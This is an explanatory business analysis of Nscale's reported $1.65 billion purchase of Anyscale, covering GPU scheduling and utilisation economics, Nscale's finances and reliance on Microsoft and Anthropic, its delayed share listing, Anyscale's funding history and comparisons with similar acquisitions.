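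The clearest argument for designing software and hardware together comes from how a scheduler places a job. Suppose a training job uses 64 GPUs. In each step, every GPU calculates for two seconds and then exchanges results with the others. The exchange takes 0.1 seconds if all 64 are in the same rack, but one second if they are spread across different racks, because the connections between racks are slower.

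A scheduler that has only a list of free GPUs might split a 64-worker job evenly between two half-empty racks. Each step would then take 3 seconds, and a job of 12,000 steps would take ten hours. In a single 72-GPU rack, each step would take 2.1 seconds and the job would take seven hours. If no rack has 64 free GPUs, the job would still finish sooner by waiting for one that does, as long as the wait is less than three hours.

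Choosing the right rack often helps less than in this example, because many programs exchange some results while they are still calculating. NVIDIA reported a 13% gain from placing Ray actors on closely connected GPUs.

NVIDIA got that gain without owning Anyscale. BTW Media made the same objection to the merger's logic, arguing that cloud providers already publish information about how their machines connect and that outside engineers already use it to improve open-source schedulers. Common ownership could still give Anyscale's engineers information that a data-centre company may be reluctant to share, such as which racks keep overheating. They could also influence the design of a building before Nscale orders the equipment. These advantages are plausible but probably smaller than the gain from having a good scheduler at all.

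The companies have not published a test of their combined system. BTW Media suggested that customers ask how much a finished job costs, how long it spends waiting and how well it recovers from failures. A fair test would run the same job on the same GPUs with and without the joint improvements. Otherwise, Nscale could credit its software with a gain that came from newer chips.

### Who keeps the saving

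Suppose a customer rents a GPU for $2 an hour, but the GPU spends half its time waiting for data. Each hour of useful work then costs $4. If better software keeps the GPU busy 75% of the time, a useful hour costs $2.67:

*cost of a useful hour = hourly rent ÷ share of time busy*

A job that needs 10,000 useful hours would cost $26,667 instead of $40,000. If Nscale charges by the hour, the customer keeps the entire $13,333 saving and Nscale's income from the job falls by a third. Anyscale charges for computing time too, so its fee would also fall.

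Nscale would earn as much as before if the customer used the saving to run 50% more work. If GPUs were scarce, Nscale could also rent the 6,667 freed hours to someone else, but that would only restore its original income.

Nscale could also try to raise its price. At 75% use, it could charge $3 an hour before a useful hour cost $4 again. But the Anyscale Platform also runs on other clouds, so a competitor's $2 GPU could reach 75% as well. Nscale can charge extra only for improvements that customers can't get elsewhere. If joint design raised use to 80% only in Nscale's data centres, a customer would pay Nscale at most about $2.13 an hour, or 7% more than the competitor's price.

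Charging for finished work would let Nscale keep more. If it charged $35,000 for the whole job, the customer would save $5,000, and Nscale would earn about $2.63 for each of the 13,333 GPU-hours the job took. Nscale would also take on the risk of the GPUs sitting idle. If they were busy only 40% of the time, the job would take 25,000 GPU-hours and Nscale would earn $1.40 for each.

BTW Media expects Nscale to compete more on completed work if developers routinely run their jobs on its platform. Many inference services already charge for completed work, measured by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Nscale has not announced any change to how Anyscale charges.

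GPUs can also be idle because nobody has rented them, and Nscale then bears the whole cost. Anyscale's smaller customers could rent some of these GPUs. If Nscale had 1,000 spare GPUs for 30 days and rented them all out at half price, $1 per GPU per hour, it would earn $720,000. Customers whose jobs can survive losing a machine might accept such a temporary offer.

### Two customers and a very large order book

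Nscale's finances give it good reasons to want other kinds of income. Rijo and Dina reported these figures from its filings:

| | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $140.6 million | $307.5 million |
| Net loss | $1.02 billion | $1.69 billion |
| Debt at the end of the period | $137.4 million | $5.5 billion |

The nine-month figures are preliminary. In the first half, Nscale spent $189.6 million on the direct costs of its services, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, before depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment losing value. Young data-centre companies often have high costs because they pay for new sites before those sites earn much, so this doesn't mean Nscale's GPU rentals will always lose money. Software could improve its margins, since another copy of a program costs almost nothing to produce. But Anyscale hasn't published its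 costs, and it may be losing money too.

Nscale's revenue is growing fast, but not as fast as the company had hoped. Earlier in 2026, The Information reported on documents that Goldman Sachs had prepared for Nscale's fundraising. They forecast revenue of $1.5 billion for 2026 and $30 billion for 2027, assuming that Nscale completed another deal first. To reach $1.5 billion, Nscale would now need about $1.19 billion in the last three months of the year, seven times its revenue in the previous three.

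Most of Nscale's expected growth comes from two customers, Microsoft and Anthropic. At the end of August, they accounted for up to $88.4 billion, or about 85%, of its $103.4 billion in active and signed contracts. Anthropic's part is worth up to $44.6 billion over six years (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, 2026). If either company ran into trouble or cancelled, Nscale could be left with expensive buildings and few other customers large enough to fill them.

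By 12 November the total had reached $105.8 billion, of which only $6.4 billion was in active contracts. Nscale still has to build much of the capacity it has sold. Dina reported that the Anthropic campus in West Virginia alone needs at least $30 billion more, and Rijo noted that nobody had yet committed that financing.

Anyscale's customers would make Nscale less dependent on Microsoft and Anthropic, but neither Nscale nor Anyscale has disclosed enough to calculate by how much. The effect would be larger on Nscale's current revenue than on its future contracts. If Anyscale had brought in $50 million in the first half, for example, it would have made up about a quarter of the two companies' combined revenue. But to reduce Microsoft and Anthropic's share of the August contracts from 85% to 80%, Nscale would need another $7.1 billion of contracts from other customers. Software fees alone are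 unlikely to provide that much, so Anyscale's customers would have to rent a great many of Nscale's GPUs.

The purchase also does little to make the existing large contracts more profitable. Anthropic is buying about 460 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Deutscher. If better software kept the chips busier, Anthropic would get more work done, but Nscale would probably receive the same payment.

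### Would customers on other clouds trust Anyscale?

Some of Anyscale's customers chose it because it didn't rent out its own data centres and had little reason to prefer one cloud over another. After the sale, a customer using CoreWeave's machines would be paying a company owned by Nscale, a CoreWeave competitor. Anyscale may also know how much computing the customer uses and when that use is growing, which Nscale's sales staff would find very useful.

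Nscale and Anyscale reply that customers will still be able to choose their infrastructure. They have a strong reason to mean it, because Nscale would lose much of what it paid for if customers felt trapped and left.

But Nscale could keep this promise and still favour its own data centres. For example, it could waive Anyscale's fee for customers who rent its GPUs. At the assumed 20% fee, $100,000 of computing would cost $120,000 with the platform on another cloud and $100,000 on Nscale's. Patience listed this kind of bundling among the things to watch. Nscale could also give customers in its own data centres better support.

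BTW Media noted that the companies had not announced any commitment to offer the same features everywhere, or any rules on where the platform places customers' work. A cautious customer could ask for both in its contract, along with equal software prices on every cloud and a ban on sharing its usage data with Nscale's sales staff. Large customers are more likely to get such terms than small ones.

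Nscale has less reason to push Anyscale's customers towards its data centres while it is still building them. In September it had 461,000 GPUs active or under contract, far more than it had installed, so much of its new capacity will go to customers who have already signed. The incentive will grow if Nscale finishes the data centres and has GPUs left over.

Nscale also has a strong reason to keep Anyscale working well on Azure. Microsoft, which sells Anyscale's product there, is an Nscale customer with contracts worth up to about $43.8 billion. Amazon and Google don't have the same leverage over Nscale, so Anyscale customers on their clouds have more reason to ask for written guarantees.

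### A delayed listing and no joint product yet

Nscale planned to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2026. Investors had valued it at $14.6 billion in March, and Deutscher cited a Bloomberg report that it hoped to raise up to $3 billion from the listing. Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026) reports that before the listing, Nscale raised $3.36 billion privately in September, slightly less than the $3.5 billion it wanted.

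The plan began to slip in November. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed a report that executives were considering a delay until 2027, though Reuters couldn't verify it. The $35 billion is probably the value Nscale hoped investors would put on the whole company, 2.4 times its March valuation. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* was sceptical and called the company a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds.

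On 4 December, the delay appeared to be settled. Nscale had moved the listing to 2027 and was considering the first quarter, most likely March, according to *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), a second-hand report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The report attributes the delay to investors' changing confidence in AI infrastructure and construction problems in Britain and Norway. It fits the earlier news of a possible delay.

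Nscale's chief operating officer told staff in November that the company would pause non-essential hiring for a few months and cut unnecessary spending, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). The pause mainly affects office support staff rather than the people building data centres. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees to 1,100 during the year, and Anyscale's 200 employees would add another 18%.

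A later listing doesn't prevent Nscale from completing the purchase, but Nscale will have to rely on lenders and private investors for longer. It may then have to weigh spending on Anyscale's engineers against spending on buildings it has already promised to Microsoft and Anthropic. By early December, there was no public sign that the two companies had launched a joint product or that Anyscale's customers could choose Nscale's machines.

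## Anyscale's funding rounds and the $1.65 billion price

Anyscale raised about $260 million between 2019 and 2022, and the last valuation it announced was $1 billion. Bloomberg reported a sale price of $1.65 billion, which would give investors who bought in at the $1 billion valuation only a modest return. Whether the price makes sense for Nscale depends mainly on Anyscale's revenue, which Anyscale did not disclose when it announced the deal.

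### The money Anyscale raised

Startups usually raise money in rounds, named by letter, in which investors buy newly created shares. Anyscale's own announcements give these figures:

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 17 December 2019 | $20.6 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Not given |
| Series B | 21 October 2020 | $40 million | NEA | Not given |
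| Series C | 8 December 2021 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz and Addition | $1 billion |
| Series C extension | 23 August 2022 | $99 million | Addition and Intel Capital | Not given |
| Total | | $259.6 million | | |

Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Addition invest in young companies. Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm, is the only investor that Anyscale named in all four rounds. Ant Financial also took part in the first round, according to the launch announcement Anyscale released through Business Wire, though the copy on Anyscale's website doesn't mention Ant. Intel and Ant had also sponsored the Berkeley lab behind Ray.

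Most of this money arrived before Anyscale had much to sell. In *Anyscale Announces $40M in Series B Funding Led by NEA*, Nishihara (2020) wrote that the company's first paid product was in private testing. The product went on general sale only with the Series C, when Anyscale (2021) reported total funding of $160 million.

Other accounts of the later rounds differ slightly. SiliconANGLE's *Anyscale raises $100M and launches distributed, multicloud application development platform* (2021) appeared a day before the date on the company's release and gave the total as $160.6 million, which is the same sum with less rounding. Anyscale (2022) described the 2022 round in its release as "another $99 million in Series C funding", while Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Addition, called it an extension in *Addition Leads Series C Extension to Anyscale*. A list that shows a single $199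 million Series C therefore covers the same money as the table.

Fundrise's *Anyscale*, a page by an investor in the company, dates the last funding to 6 September 2022, two weeks after the announcement. The final payment may have arrived then. The page also gives a $1 billion valuation for that funding, which Anyscale's release does not include. Fundrise may have had better information, or it may have repeated the figure from December 2021.

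The December figure is more informative because a new investor, Addition, had to agree to the price. Only existing investors took part in the extension.

Fundrise lists no later round, so Anyscale apparently went almost four years without raising more. At $300,000 per employee, a staff of 200 costs $60 million a year, or $240 million over four years, which is nearly everything Anyscale had ever raised. It probably had fewer employees for part of that time, but it also had to pay for computers. By 2026, Anyscale must have been earning a fair amount, borrowing or running short of cash. Its finances would have made a big difference in the negotiations, because a company that is short of cash often can't wait for a better offer.

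### How the price compares

| Compared with | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | $1.65 billion ÷ $259.6 million | 6.4 times |
| Last announced valuation | $1.65 billion ÷ $1 billion | 1.65 times |
| Employees | $1.65 billion ÷ 200 | About $8 million each |
| Nscale's March 2026 valuation | $1.65 billion ÷ $14.6 billion | 11% |

The second line is less impressive once time is taken into account. From 8 December 2021 to 30 July 2026 is 4.64 years, so the yearly growth is:

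*(1.65 ÷ 1)^(1 ÷ 4.64) − 1 = 11.4%*

This growth rate depends on whether the $1 billion valuation was "pre-money", which excludes the new investment, or "post-money", which includes it. Anyscale didn't say which. If it was pre-money, the company was worth $1.1 billion after receiving the $100 million, and the growth rate falls to 9.1% a year. If Fundrise is right that the $1 billion valuation also applied in August 2022, growth from that date was 13.6% a year.

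None of these rates is bad, but venture capital investors need much larger gains from their successful companies because they expect many others to fail. Many startups later struggled to match the valuations they had received around December 2021, near the peak of a boom in technology shares, so selling for 65% more is a decent result by comparison.

The price per employee equals 27 years of pay, assuming $300,000 a year. At that price, Nscale is paying for more than labour. It also gets a working product, paying customers, and a team whose members hold several of the votes on Ray's steering committee, none of which it could get quickly by hiring 200 good engineers.

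This is a big purchase for Nscale. Nscale (2026) announced in March that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Anyscale's reported price of $1.65 billion is more than four-fifths of the amount raised.

### Why investors' returns differ

The $1.65 billion price is 6.4 times what investors put into Anyscale, but they won't receive all of it because founders and employees also own part of the company. If the investors owned 60% at the time of the sale, they would receive $990 million, or 3.8 times what they paid.

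Returns also vary a lot between rounds. A simplified example shows why the Series C investors would do worse than the valuations suggest. Assume that Anyscale had 100 million shares after that round, each worth $10. It then sold 9.9 million more at the same price to raise the $99 million in 2022, and gave employees 15 million over the following years. Nscale's money is now split between 124.9 million shares:

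*$1.65 billion ÷ 124.9 million = $13.21 a share*

The Series C investors make 32%, or 6.2% a year, rather than 65%, because the new shares have diluted them, making each old share a smaller part of the company. Someone who bought at $2 a share in an earlier round would get 6.6 times their money from the same sale. Anyscale has not announced share prices for any round, so the real returns could be quite different.

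Investors in startups also usually hold preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before holders of ordinary shares, such as founders and employees. In the most common version, the investor chooses between getting the original investment back and taking a proportional part of the sale price. If Anyscale had sold for $600 million, the Series C investors' 10 million shares in the example would have been worth about $48 million, so they would have taken their $100 million back instead. At $1.65 billion the shares are worth $132 million, so the preference makes no difference.

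A "participating" preference gives investors more, because they get their money back and also share in the rest. If all of Anyscale's investors had this right, they would receive the first $259.6 million, and the remaining $1.39 billion would come to $11.13 a share. The Series C investors would receive $211 million. An employee with 10,000 shares would get $111,300 instead of $132,100. Anyscale's announcements don't describe its preferences, so employees can't calculate their payout from the $1.65 billion price.

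The $1.65 billion price isn't enough to work out what Fundrise would receive for its Anyscale shares, even though the number it holds is known. Equibles' *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC* (2026) lists 510,880 shares, which the fund valued at $2.49 million, or $4.88 each, on 31 March 2026, four months before the announcement. If Anyscale had 250 million shares of equal rank, Nscale's price would come to $6.60 a share, 35% above the fund's March valuation. With 400 million shares, it would come to about $4.13, or 15% below. The listing doesn't give the price Fundrise paid or the type of shares it holds.

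### Cash or Nscale shares

If Nscale has published the form of payment since July, it will be in the company's prospectus, most likely in a note to the accounts on important events after 30 June. US rules can also require a company listing its shares to include the accounts of a business it is buying, only if that business is large enough compared with the buyer.

An all-cash deal would be the simplest for Anyscale's owners. In July, Nscale arranged a $900 million revolving credit facility, which it can borrow from when needed, according to The Next Web. The facility alone wouldn't cover the $1.65 billion price, but the private funding Nscale raised in September would cover it twice over. Nscale also needs that funding for data centres, so it has a good reason to pay at least partly in shares.

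At Nscale's March valuation, $1.65 billion of new shares would give Anyscale's owners about 10% of the combined company:

*1.65 ÷ (14.6 + 1.65) = 10.2%*

If the contract fixed that number of shares, the owners would bear the risk of later changes in Nscale's value. The 10.2% would be worth $3.6 billion if the combined company reached the $35 billion that Nscale reportedly hopes for, and $0.8 billion if investors valued it at $8 billion. These figures ignore any further shares Nscale issues. The contract could instead fix the value in dollars and adjust the number of shares, which would move the risk to Nscale's existing shareholders.

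Nscale would have more reason to offer shares if it thought investors had valued them generously. Nscale's March valuation was about 52 times its annualised revenue for the first half of 2026. Anyscale's owners would be exchanging a software company for shares in a company betting on data centres it has yet to build.

Anyscale's former owners might also have to wait to sell their shares. According to Rijo, Nscale expects its directors, executives and nearly all other holders to sign agreements not to sell for 180 days. If the agreements covered the former owners and Nscale listed in March 2027, they couldn't sell until about September 2027. The September 2026 prospectus left the price range blank, so the value of their shares was still unclear.

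Some of the money may go to employees as a reward for staying, though BTW Media noted that the companies had disclosed no retention package. Bloomberg's figure may or may not include such payments. If it included $150 million of them, Anyscale's shareholders would receive $1.5 billion, which is 1.5 times the old valuation.

### Growth of 70% in one quarter

The quarterly growth of more than 70% that Anyscale reported in July is much faster than 70% in a year. If Anyscale kept it up for four quarters, revenue would grow more than eightfold:

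*1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 = 8.35*

Reuters called the growth sequential, meaning growth from the previous quarter. The Next Web reported 70% growth in the latest quarter without stating the comparison period, so readers could easily take it to mean growth from the same quarter a year earlier.

Percentage growth does not measure a company's size. A business whose revenue rises from $1 million to $1.7 million has grown by 70%, as has one whose revenue rises from $20 million to $34 million, but the second is 20 times larger and worth far more to Nscale.

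One customer could also account for much of the increase. Suppose quarterly revenue rose from $10 million to $17 million, and Anyscale earns 60 cents for each hour a customer uses a GPU. A single customer running an extra 3,800 GPUs day and night for the quarter would add about $5 million, and revenue from all other customers would have grown by only 20%. If that customer was doing one large training run, the $5 million could disappear the next quarter.

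Anyscale's revenue also depends on which version of its product customers use. For a GPU that costs $3 an hour with a 60-cent fee, Anyscale might record 60 cents of revenue from a customer using their own cloud account and $3.60 from one using the hosted version, which includes the machine. Anyscale would keep 60 cents in both cases, so customers moving to the hosted version could raise revenue sharply without raising profit.

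BTW Media noted that Anyscale did not disclose its gross margin, customer retention or customer concentration. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so it would show which of the two cases above applies. Retention would show whether customers stay, and concentration would show how much revenue depends on the largest ones. A company that chooses one number to publish will choose a good one, so the 70% is weak evidence of what Anyscale will earn in 2027.

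### The price as a multiple of revenue

Buyers often compare software companies by dividing the price by a year's revenue. Here are two hypothetical cases for Anyscale:

| Annual revenue | Price ÷ revenue | Revenue per employee | Growth needed for the price to equal 10 times revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 33 times | $250,000 | 3.3-fold |
| $100 million | 16.5 times | $500,000 | 1.65-fold |

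Both multiples are high and only make sense if Nscale expects fast growth. In the $50 million case, revenue would have to reach $165 million for the price to be ten times revenue. That would take about seven months at 70% growth a quarter, or two and a quarter years at 70% a year.

Fast growth also makes the multiple ambiguous. If Anyscale's last four quarters brought in $7 million, $8 million, $10 million and $17 million, its revenue for the year was $42 million and the price is 39 times that. A seller would prefer to multiply the latest quarter by four, which gives $68 million and a multiple of 24. Both calculations are correct, so anyone quoting a multiple for this deal should say which revenue they used.

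Profitability could matter even more. If the whole $50 million came from the hosted version at the prices above, Anyscale would have about $8.3 million left after paying for the machines. The $1.65 billion price would be almost 200 times that amount, which is very expensive. If the $50 million were all software fees, Anyscale would keep most of it, and a buyer could defend the price if growth continued.

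### Similar purchases

The closest comparison is CoreWeave's purchase of Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers record and compare training experiments. CoreWeave is another neocloud, and it also made its purchase shortly before listing its shares, agreeing to the deal in March 2025. NVIDIA agreed in 2024 to buy Run:ai, whose software is more like Anyscale's because it divides GPUs among the jobs on a cluster. The prices of both deals come from press reports. In May 2026, Nebius bought Eigen AI, which makes AI cheaper to run, for $643 million, according to The Next Web.

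| Buyer and company | Price | Earlier valuation | Money raised | Price ÷ valuation | Price ÷ money raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nscale, Anyscale | $1.65 billion | $1 billion | $260 million | 1.65 | 6.4 |
| CoreWeave, Weights & Biases | About $1.7 billion | $1.25 billion | About $250 million | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| NVIDIA, Run:ai | About $700 million | – | $118 million | – | 5.9 |
| Nebius, Eigen AI | $643 million | – | – | – | – |

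Anyscale's price looks normal next to these. Weights & Biases had raised almost as much as Anyscale and sold for almost the same price. But investors who bought in at its 2023 valuation had waited less than two years for their gain, while those who joined Anyscale in December 2021 had waited more than four and a half.

The similar ratios of price to money raised are probably partly a coincidence. A company can raise a lot and waste it, or raise little because its customers already cover its costs. Three deals are also a very small sample, and startups that sell for less than they raised tend not to disclose the price. The comparison is some evidence that Nscale didn't pay a very unusual amount, but CoreWeave could have overpaid too.

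Other companies wanted the same kind of software as Nscale. In July 2026, the chipmaker Qualcomm bought Modular, which makes a compiler, a tool that translates programs into instructions for a chip. "Everyone's wanting to move up the stack," Nscale's product chief, Dan Bathurst, told Bloomberg, according to The Next Web. That demand would have helped Anyscale, which hired Qatalyst Partners, a bank known for selling technology companies.

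Nscale says Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley advised it on the purchase. Rijo names both among the three lead banks for Nscale's planned share listing, so they stood to gain if the purchase made Nscale more attractive to investors. Their involvement is therefore poor evidence that the price was fair. A competing offer would be better evidence, but the July announcements don't mention one.
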